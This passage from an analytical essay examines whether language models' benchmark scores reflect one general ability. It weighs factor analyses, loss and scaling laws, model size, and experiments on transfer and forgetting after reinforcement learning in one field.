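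Differences in model size may well explain some of the positive correlations that remain after detrending. Developers often release a large model and a small one at about the same time, and the large one usually scores higher on every benchmark.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. He compares models released from March 2023 to March 2024 with models released from April to September 2024 on the same five tests. The first component accounts for 92% of the variance in the earlier period and 77% in the later one, while the average score rises from 59% to 80%. His interpretation is that firms all took the same approach at first, using larger networks and more data, and then began to specialise, for example in programming or in long chains of reasoning.

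The difference between these periods could easily be chance, because each contains only seven models. A first component explaining 92% of the variance corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.90, and one explaining 77% to about 0.71. With seven models, the 95% interval for a single correlation runs from 0.46 to 0.99 if the correlation is 0.90, and from −0.09 to 0.95 if it is 0.71. Averaging over ten pairs of tests reduces this uncertainty less than averaging ten independent correlations would, because all ten pairs use the same seven models.

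The fall in average correlation from 0.90 to 0.71 could also come from a narrower range of general ability in the second period, even if no developer specialised. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, the average correlation is G/(G + S), where G is the variance that general ability contributes to each raw score and S is the variance specific to the test. A correlation of 0.90 requires G to be 9 times S, and a correlation of 0.71 requires it to be about 2.4 times S. If S stays the same, a drop of about half in the standard deviation of general ability would account for the whole decline.

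A reduction of that size is plausible. The earlier period lasted more than a year, compared with six months for the later one, and included both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models. The average score was 80%, so some of the easier tests were probably also close to their ceilings, which leaves less room for strong models to outscore the others. Psychologists have reported that correlations are similarly weaker among more able people, and they too have struggled to separate real specialisation from features of the tests.

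Krakauer argues that release dates can't explain the decline from 92% to 77% because models within one period are nearly contemporary. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and he estimates that MATH scores were rising by 34 percentage points a year, so part of the 92% may come from progress over time. He also attaches importance to the match between the later period's 77% and the figure for all 19 models after detrending. That match could be a coincidence, since the earlier period's 92% differs from the detrended figure.

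If developers had specialised, a second factor might have appeared. In the later period, the second eigenvalue was 0.56, below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.80, and no second factor passed the test in any of Krakauer's analyses. This is weak evidence against specialisation, since seven models are too few to detect a modest second factor.

Krakauer reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for models released after September 2024, but only four of them had scores on the four tests he used. Four models can produce at most three non-zero eigenvalues, and these average more than 1 even for random data. He acknowledges that he can't test this result. Larger samples published in 2026 don't show a collapse of the general factor. In these, the first factor or component accounts for 75 to 79% of the variance in sets of 10 and 12 benchmarks.

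Krakauer puts even more emphasis on a change in the first component's direction, meaning the relative weights it gives to the tests. When he added DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, the direction turned by 6.4 degrees. The old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so the weights hardly changed. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample turned the direction by 5.6 degrees, which suggests that one unusual model caused the change rather than a new era.

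### Negative correlations that the arithmetic guarantees

Krakauer also infers specialisation from the correlations that remain after subtracting the first component. Seven of the ten are negative, and their average is −0.24, so he concludes that beneath the general factor, models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the average would have been close to −0.24 even without such trade-offs.

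The first component gives the five tests almost equal weights, between 0.44 and 0.46. If the weights were exactly equal, subtracting the component would mean subtracting each model's average standardised score from its score on every test. A model with standardised scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 has an average of 0.9, so its leftovers would be 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. The five leftovers would add up to zero for every model.

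A total that is always zero has no variance. The variance of a total equals the sum of the five variances plus the covariances of the 20 ordered pairs of tests. If each leftover has a variance v and the average covariance is c, then

0 = 5v + 20c, so c/v = −1/4

For k tests with equal weights and equal leftover variances, the average leftover correlation must therefore be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. Slightly unequal weights and variances can easily change this to −0.24. Data from a single-cause model with no trade-offs would give the same average.

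The arithmetic determines the average of the leftover correlations, but not which pairs are positive or negative. In Krakauer's data, the leftover correlation is 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond, 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. He describes the first pair as reasoning and the second as execution, meaning carrying out routine steps. The same grouping appears in the detrended scores, where nothing forces correlations to be negative. In those scores, GSM8K correlates at 0.90 with HumanEval but only 0.47 with GPQA Diamond.

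The correlation of 0.47 is still positive, so models that were ahead of the trend on school arithmetic also tended to be ahead of it on graduate-level science. This is hard to reconcile with a trade-off between the two.

The grouping could also reflect difficulty. GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier tests in their fields, while MATH and GPQA Diamond are hard. If a single ability rises steadily, scores on easy tests climb first and then level off, while scores on hard tests climb later. Medium-strength models would then look relatively good at the easy pair and the strongest models at the hard pair. Researchers would need easy and hard tests of both reasoning and execution to rule this out.

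Krakauer notes that on four tests, four of the six leftover correlations had the same sign in both periods. He takes this as evidence of genuine trade-offs. But with four tests, the leftover correlations must average −0.33, so most of them will be negative in any period. If three-quarters are negative each time, about four of the six signs will match by chance.

### Epoch AI's "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider range of tests, including some of operating a computer or interpreting video. It uses benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. Where a model has several reasoning settings, the analysis takes its best score on each benchmark. It fills in missing scores using scores from the five most similar models.

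The first component's listed weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30. It accounts for about half of the variance, well below the figures from most other studies. One likely reason is the wider range of tests. Recent models also probably differ less in overall ability than models in a sample that goes back to the earliest ones.

The second component is barely larger than components from random data. It gives positive weights to tests of agentic tasks, such as office work or operating a desktop computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, including GPT-5 and three versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI considers this pattern consistent with Anthropic's known emphasis on agents and coding.

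That interpretation is reasonable, but shared ancestry could produce some of the component. Successive Claude models are related, as are the versions of GPT-4o, so the analysis may be comparing two families more than ten independent models. Filling in missing scores from similar models could make related models look even more alike, because the most similar model will often be a relative.

The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate benchmark questions on 18 kinds of ability, points out that factors depend on which models happen to exist, and the population of models changes every few months. If OpenAI's next models were as good with computers as Anthropic's, "Claudiness" could disappear even though no Claude model had changed. The team's other objection, that Epoch AI used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests, is weaker because the list of benchmarks doesn't support it.

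### Two worlds that produce the same scores

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that could explain why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in its results. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. The "contingent" world is the purest form of the developer-effort explanation. In it, models have many separate abilities and each takes separate work to improve, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything.

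A simple calculation shows how effort could create a general factor. Suppose that a model's score in each field rises with the logarithm of what its developer spent on that field. Spending on a field equals the total budget multiplied by the field's share of it, so the logarithm of spending is the logarithm of the budget plus the logarithm of the share. Let the first have a standard deviation of 1 across models and the second a standard deviation of 0.6. In other words, budgets typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7, and shares by a factor of 1.8. If the shares vary independently, which is nearly true when there are many fields, any two fields correlate at

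1/(1 + 0.6²) = 0.74

This correlation is almost the same as the average in Ilić and Gignac's data. It is positive even though money developers spend on law can't be spent on medicine. Similarly, households have to choose between spending on a larger house and a better car, but richer households tend to have both.

The general factor in this example is the developer's budget, a single cause of the scores that lies outside the model. The abilities inside the model are unrelated. Factor analysis can't distinguish this case from a general ability inside the model, but an experiment could. If developer effort alone explained the correlations, training a copy of a model on law would leave its scores in medicine unchanged.

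The explanation also accounts for the importance of release date, because budgets, data and engineering teams have grown, so developers can improve more fields with each new model. It accounts for narrower factors too, because firms divide their effort differently. Epoch AI treats "Claudiness" as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. But a deep world in which each field also requires some specific skill would produce the same pattern.

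Epoch AI sees stronger evidence against broad transfer in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces where models practise the tasks of one industry. Developers would have less reason to spend this way if practice at one task improved everything. But, as Epoch AI recognises, the spending is also compatible with broad transfer. A firm might buy accounting practice material because it helps most with accounting, even if it also helps somewhat in other fields.

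AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised systems on a range of language tasks. Their performance is difficult to explain if every ability needs its own investment, because their developers had not worked on each of those tasks separately.

The two worlds are extremes, and the sampling and mutualism accounts lie between them because, in both accounts, work on one ability can help some of the others. Evidence against the contingent world therefore does not necessarily support a single underlying ability.

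### Tasks that developers did not prepare for

Epoch AI proposed testing the developer-effort explanation with an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark. If scores on it followed general capability, developers' separate preparation for it could not explain the correlation. But outsiders don't know what a model's training data contains, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) comes close to such a test. Models have to choose the best next move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch AI keeps the game's identity, the prompt, the example positions and the models' answers secret so that developers can't prepare for the test. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that AI systems have nevertheless improved at the puzzles, and that they rebuild large software packages nearly as well in rarely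 used programming languages as in common ones.

Both results count against the idea that developers' effort alone explains the correlations. Firms are unlikely to have invested in a game they can't identify, and they have little commercial reason to invest much in obscure programming languages, so something the models learned from other training must have helped.

It is less clear how far that help extends. The game is well known, so ordinary training text probably includes its rules and some discussion of strategy, and practice at chess or mathematical search might carry over to it. Planning a program is much the same task in any language. Under the sampling account, we should expect large gains in these cases because the old and new tasks share so many processes. Epoch AI itself says it is uncertain how well models generalise to tasks further from the training data, including those whose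 results are hard to check.

The secret game could better test whether preparation for benchmarks explains the general factor if Epoch AI used it to compare models as well as track their progress. Developers have an incentive to prepare for well-known benchmarks, and some may prioritize high scores over the abilities they are meant to measure. If preparation explains most of the general factor, models released at the same time should rank quite differently on the secret game than on public tests. If the rankings agree, separate preparation for each test can't be the main cause of the factor, although model size or a few widely shared processes could be.

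## Model size and prediction loss as a possible single cause

If language models have one general ability, it probably comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. Larger networks and more text improve the predictions, and models that predict text better also tend to do better at mathematics, law and programming. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the strongest version of this claim in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that the many other methods in modern AI are "mostly *harnessing* the intelligence" that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

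### Loss and scaling laws

Loss, like the perplexity that Wu and colleagues measured, is higher when a model predicts text badly. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives every possible next token a probability. If "chocolate" gets a probability of 0.1, the loss on that token is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. A better model that gives it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 on that token. The model's loss, also called its log-perplexity, is the average over all tokens in a large sample of text.

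Loss falls in a regular way as training grows. A common form of this scaling law is

L = h + c/C^γ

where L is the loss and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, with its 2 trillion tokens, took about 8 × 10²³ operations. The constant h is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate h, c and γ by training models of several sizes. If γ is 0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the part of the loss above h by 11%.

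That is a slow improvement, but according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compute has grown about tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, which could explain much of the link between release date and benchmark scores. Better prediction might bring broad ability, according to the same thesis, because text on the internet records the results of human thinking, such as political arguments and mathematical reasoning, and a network has to imitate those results to predict the text well. This is plausible, but a network could make these predictions with one general ability or with many specific ones.

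### Compression and benchmark averages

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested how closely prediction and benchmark scores are related. They measured how well each model predicts text by how well it compresses text, since any predictor can also be used for compression. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.1, the token takes about 3.3 bits to store, and at 0.2 it takes about 2.3. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers compared bits per character instead of bits per token.

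The study covered 31 base models, which have had no training after pretraining, and 12 benchmarks in three areas. It used recent text that was unlikely to be in the models' training data: web pages for knowledge and common sense, GitHub code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. In each area, the correlation between bits per character and average benchmark score was about −0.95, so a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variance in average scores.

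The result covers models from many organisations, with different designs and training data, so it isn't specific to one developer's models. But the researchers excluded poorly trained models, whose scores are noisy, and included models specialised in code or mathematics only when analysing those areas. Models that are unusually good at both predicting and writing code strengthen the correlation for programming. Loss on code may therefore improve partly independently of loss on other text, in which case loss is several related quantities.

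Among general-purpose models, losses on different kinds of text move closely together. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took the base models behind 19 reasoning models, measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and found strong correlations between the three losses.

However, loss is itself a test score. It measures how well a model predicts text, and its high correlation with other scores gives it a high loading on the general factor. Ivanov gives an example in which loss would be a poor measure of capability: a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be capable of almost anything. So people who call loss the single cause presumably mean whatever property of the network makes its predictions good.

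### Compute and benchmark scores within a family

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) directly connected compute to a general factor. It analysed 77 base models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. The first principal component of the benchmark scores accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

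Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the linear fit accounted for more than 90% of the variance (R² above 0.9). Some families gained more capability than others from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues could also predict GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from its scores on simpler benchmarks, after fitting the relationship only on models weaker than GPT-3.5.

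This is good evidence that scores depend on a few broad dimensions, and that compute affects them strongly. But their equation for a model's capabilities shows why it is weak evidence for a single ability:

S = θ log C + ν

Here S is a list of capability values, and θ and ν are lists of constants for the family. If the models in a family differ only in compute, every capability in S is a function of the same number. Even unrelated capabilities would then rise together and correlate perfectly, and a factor analysis of that family would find a single factor. Ruan and colleagues report that the second and third components also generally followed compute within families.

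### Separating size from capability

A statistical model can include size as a separate variable, which most of the factor analyses in earlier sections did not. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns compares three ways to describe benchmark scores:

| Model | Where capabilities come from | Error in each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model | The correlations between scores, ignoring size | Yes |
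| Observational scaling law | Principal components of the scores, which then follow compute | No |
| Structured capabilities model | Size affects capabilities, which affect scores | Yes |

The third is Kearns's own. He fitted all three to Hugging Face leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks. The structured model fitted better than the factor models on measures that penalise complexity, and it lacked their dominant factor. He argues that this factor was a proxy for model size. The structured model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

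Neither of these two separate comparisons directly tests one ability against several. The advantage in prediction could come mostly from allowing for error. The absence of a dominant factor is more relevant, because it suggests that much of what looked general was the effect of size. But if larger networks score higher because they have more of a single general ability, removing the effect of size also removes that ability. The remaining variation could also contain a weaker general factor, spread over several capabilities as happens when factors are rotated.

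Kearns's result therefore supports size as a common influence on scores, without showing what size influences.

### A common influence without a common ability

Better nutrition makes children taller and gives them stronger bones and healthier teeth. In a country with very unequal diets, these traits would correlate even though they don't depend on a shared ability. Compute could likewise improve many of a language model's skills, making them correlate across models without a shared ability.

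Compute could have a tiny effect on each skill and still make benchmark scores correlate strongly. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of 100 skills, each with a variance of 1, and that no two benchmarks share a skill. Compute accounts for 3% of the variance in each skill, and nothing else connects them, so any two skills correlate at 0.03. The variance of a benchmark score is then 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.03 = 397, and the covariance of two scores is 100 × 100 × 0.03 = 300. The scores therefore correlate at 300/397, or 0.76, slightly more than the average in Ilić and Gignac's data.

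Loss would fit this account because it averages over predictions that need a wide range of skills. If loss depended on 10,000 other skills, each with the same weak link to compute, it would correlate at −0.87 with a single benchmark and −0.99 with the average of twelve. Thousands of nearly unrelated skills could therefore produce the −0.95 correlation that Huang and colleagues found.

The other two accounts also predict that scale improves everything. In the sampling account, a larger network trained on more text could have more of the small processes, or stronger ones, which would raise scores on every benchmark. In the mutualism account, more compute raises the limits on all the abilities, and the abilities then amplify one another's gains. With five abilities and links of 0.158, as in the earlier example, raising every limit by one unit eventually raises every ability by 1/(1 − 4 × 0.158),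 or 2.7 units, of which one comes directly from the higher limit and the rest from the links between abilities.

Whichever account is right, we should therefore expect all the scores to rise with scale. The accounts differ more clearly about models with the same amount of training. If compute or loss alone connected benchmark scores, the scores would be uncorrelated among models with equal compute or equal loss.

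### Models of equal size or equal compute

Ilić and Gignac's data allow a rough calculation for size. Suppose that tests correlate at r only because of a general factor, and that size correlates with this factor at c and has no other effect on the scores. Keeping size fixed removes a share c² of the factor's variance, so the correlation between tests becomes

r(1 − c²)/(1 − rc²)

Their values of 0.73 for r and 0.54 for c give a correlation of 0.66 between tests among models with equal numbers of parameters, so most of the correlation would remain. Even if size correlated with the factor at 0.9, tests would still correlate at 0.34 among these models.

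That seems to conflict with Kearns's view that the dominant factor is a stand-in for model size. The two studies used different tests and samples, which may explain the disagreement. Parameter count is also a poor measure of training, since a small model trained on far more text can outperform a large one. Compute also accounts for the amount of text, so it would probably correlate more strongly with the factor.

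Compute doesn't account for the quality of the training text, though, which has a large effect on benchmark results. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small networks with combinations of the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed for the same benchmark results by a factor of about 12, while better recipes, such as improved network designs, reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

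Models with equal compute can therefore differ widely in capability. Patel and Han used a combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, so their main result doesn't show whether better text improved all ten or only some. A supporter of the single-cause account could reply that the cause is loss rather than compute, and that good text matters because it lowers loss. Patel and Han could not check this, because a model's loss on any fixed sample of text depends partly on how closely the sample resembles the model's training text.

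### Models of equal loss

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this stage. Kaplan considers loss a good forecast of a model's strength immediately after pretraining.

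A Japanese summary of his post, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists approximate losses for four OpenAI models alongside their scores on a general capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Prediction loss can't be the only broad influence on finished models, because models with nearly equal losses can have different index scores. The o3 model scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses are almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss still seems to matter, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o and scores 10 points higher.

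*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differ little in pretraining loss, so OpenAI's progress in between, except for GPT-4.5, must have come almost entirely from training after pretraining.

The flat stretch may be partly an effect of measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures are adjusted for this. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025), which extends the work on compression to many programming languages, shows that bits per character equal the loss per token multiplied by the number of tokens per character. If a new system uses fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves.

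Ivanov adjusted for differences in tokens and still found large gains at equal loss. He predicted the scores of his 19 reasoning models on Epoch AI's capability index from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date, which together explained 90% of the variance. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best openly available reasoning models were improving about twice as fast, at 13.3 points a year. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

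Further training can even make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Huang and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models from their main analysis because these models have learned to predict answers to requests rather than text in general. This may be why Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling.

None of this shows how many abilities the later training improves. A capability index reduces all the benchmarks to one number, so a gain of 22 points could be a uniform improvement or a very large one in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found some evidence of uneven gains. Progress on three of its four capability measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but progress on the fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, did not. That benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working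 code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on tasks with these restrictions. If so, this training improves some skills much more than others, but a single benchmark is weak evidence for that.

To find out which benchmark scores remain correlated at equal loss, researchers would need separate scores on each benchmark for many models whose base models predict text equally well. If all the scores still rose and fell together, something other than loss would have to connect them. The cause could be a general ability that develops later, overlapping processes, or the amount of effort developers put into later training.

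### Loss since early 2026

Recent data provide another check, because loss has started to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed figures for 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. All were measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

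Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates of the change range from four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests an undramatic explanation for OpenAI's figures, which is that the company struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time all at once.

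If loss were the single cause of benchmark scores, capability should have sped up at about the same time. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a matching change, though the expected change would have been easy to see. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a yearly fall of 0.156 would add about 56 points a year, more than three times the 16.6 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the leading models. The 56 is only a rough guide, because it relies on a single pair of models and on the doubtful assumption that a point means the same at every level and on both indices.

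METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering. The indices allow long answers, so they reflect both this skill and the quality of the base model's predictions. The balance between the two has varied across OpenAI's models over time. The suggestion is tentative, but it fits the gap between GPT-4o and o3. If it is right, at least two broad properties affect most benchmark scores, and developers can improve either one without the other. A factor analysis could still find a single factor if the strongest models in its sample happened to have more of both.

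## Experiments that change one ability and measure the others

When researchers train a copy of a language model in one field, the copy keeps the original's size, developer and pretraining, so none of these can explain a difference between their scores. The three accounts also predict different gains in other fields. In the earlier example of five tests, the predicted gain is 0 or 1 under a single cause, 0.64 under sampling with even improvement, and 0.30 under mutualism.

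Published experiments report gains in percentage points, not in standard deviations across models, so we can't compare them directly with these figures. The experiments can still show whether training in one field helps most others, helps only similar ones, or does harm. It is hard to know what the training changed, because a model that learns to write its answers in the form that benchmarks expect will score higher in many fields without reasoning any better.

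### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the openly available model Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The model's average on four mathematics tests rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average on four other reasoning tests, including programming and graduate-level science, rose from 30.2% to 51.0%. (The paper prints 60.0%, but the four scores average 51.0%.) On four tests that need little reasoning, its average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%.

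A later experiment with the same mathematics data found a more mixed pattern than the broad transfer these results seem to show. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table shows scores before and after training, in per cent.

| Test | Huan and colleagues: Qwen | Cheng, Huang and colleagues: Qwen | Cheng, Huang and colleagues: Gemma |
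|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

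Before training, the same Qwen model scored 10.7% on the planning test in one study and 54.3% in the other, presumably because the teams prompted it or marked its answers differently. After training, it scored about 66% in both. Most of the 55-point gain in the first study therefore can't be an improvement in planning. That study's average gain on the other reasoning tests is 20.8 points with planning included and 9.5 without it.

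Programming and science scores rose in both Qwen experiments, so some transfer is likely. Gemma's scores fell on many tests outside mathematics, but this result is harder to interpret. Its average on four mathematics tests rose by only about 2 points, compared with 12 for Qwen, so there was little improvement to transfer. On a test of software tool use, Qwen fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

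Cheng, Huang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses each method it already has. They compared the methods Qwen used on 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers to each question. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Only 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method the original model had not used on the same question.

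In their mathematical model, training keeps the methods that worked best on the practice problems, in their old proportions to one another, and drops the rest. Suppose a language model uses method A on 50% of attempts, B on 30% and C on 20%, always carries out its chosen method correctly, and stops using C after mathematics training. Its success rate then rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3/0.8) on a new task that only B can solve, and falls from 20% to zero on one that only C can solve.

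This is close to Thomson's sampling account, with methods in place of bonds. Unlike bonds, methods compete, so using one more often means using another less. The same training can therefore help one field and harm another, even if the model learns nothing new.

### Transfer between four fields

Training copies of a model in different fields also lets researchers compare transfer in each direction. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained four copies of a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-4B-Base, each on 5,000 problems from one field. The logic problems involved characters who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles came in 36 types. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

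| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Logic training raised the logic score from 21% to 98% but the puzzle score only from 2.8% to 6.2%. If the training had improved a general ability to reason, the puzzle score should have risen much more.

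The mathematics score, however, rose by 18 to 26 points whichever field the model practised. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and that almost any reinforcement learning could bring it out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites stronger evidence for this idea from earlier studies, in which Qwen models improved substantially even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. An experiment on transfer therefore needs a comparison group trained with random rewards. Without one, we can't tell how much of the 24-point gain in mathematics came from practising logic.

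Much of the apparent transfer to science may consist of learning to give an answer that the marking software accepts. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%. The model started at 8 to 11% and was still below chance after mathematics training, at 19.6%.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern with six fields and larger models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Mathematics, programming and science scores improved after training in other fields, but logic, table reading and predicting a program's output improved little without training in the same field. Transfer was also greater to easy tests than to hard ones in the same subject. The researchers attribute the difference between fields to models seeing much more mathematics, code and science in pretraining. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the pretraining data.

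### Similar and dissimilar tasks

The general factor in benchmark scores covers subjects such as law and medicine as well as mathematics. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each in mathematics, programming, or other subjects that require knowledge. Mathematics training improved programming scores, but neither mathematics nor programming training improved scores on the law, medicine, finance and fact-checking tests. Overall, the mathematics-trained copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points elsewhere.

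Training on knowledge questions improved performance in mathematics but slightly worsened it on knowledge questions. Reinforcement learning might have made the model better at using methods it already knew without teaching it the facts it needed. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so their negative result depends partly on the starting model.

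Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing models with the earlier versions their developers had trained them from. On average, scores rose by 2.9 points in the fields covered by the training and fell by 3.2 points in others. These averages are unreliable because a few models' scores changed by more than 20 points, but 12 of the 18 models got worse outside their training fields.

Even the link between mathematics and programming is uncertain. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that mathematics training improved puzzle-solving but often made programming worse. The difficulty of the problems may be one reason. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of all levels and another mainly on hard ones. The copy trained mainly on hard problems scored 5.9 points higher on a difficult mathematics competition, but it scored only 73.1% on HumanEval, a test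 of fairly easy programming, while the other copy scored 82.3%.

Transfer between closely related tasks is more consistent. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on some types of problem improved performance on other types in the same field by 6.3 points in arithmetic and 11.7 in algebra. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) trained models on four tasks in materials science. Two involved predicting a numerical property of a material, and training on either improved performance on the other. Training on these two did little for the tasks that involved categories or relationships, and most other effects were within noise.

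Thomson's sampling theory predicts greater transfer between similar tasks because they should share more processes. But researchers usually decide which tasks are similar by looking at their content, and sometimes after seeing the results. Critics of the theory made the same complaint about human tests.

### Forgetting and lost answers

Training can also make a model much worse at other tasks, which researchers call forgetting. Forgetting is most severe when the model learns by imitating written solutions instead of by reinforcement learning, in which it tries problems and receives rewards. Huan and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same mathematics problems. Its mathematics average rose to 49.8%, nearly as high as with reinforcement learning, but its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell from 45.7% to 21.1%.

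Some of these lower scores probably don't reflect a loss of ability. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen by imitation, its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 42.4% to 56.1%, while its score on another science test fell from 42.2% to exactly zero. The model can't have lost all its scientific knowledge while improving on graduate-level science questions, so it more likely stopped giving answers in the form that the second test required.

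*LogicSkills* (2026) trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical symbols and to construct examples that show an argument to be invalid. It then tested the model on a different skill, identifying which conclusions follow from a set of premises. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points, mostly because the model often wrote long derivations without reaching an answer. The share of responses that gave an answer fell from 97.3% to 61.0%, while accuracy among those responses fell from 37.7% to 35.0%.

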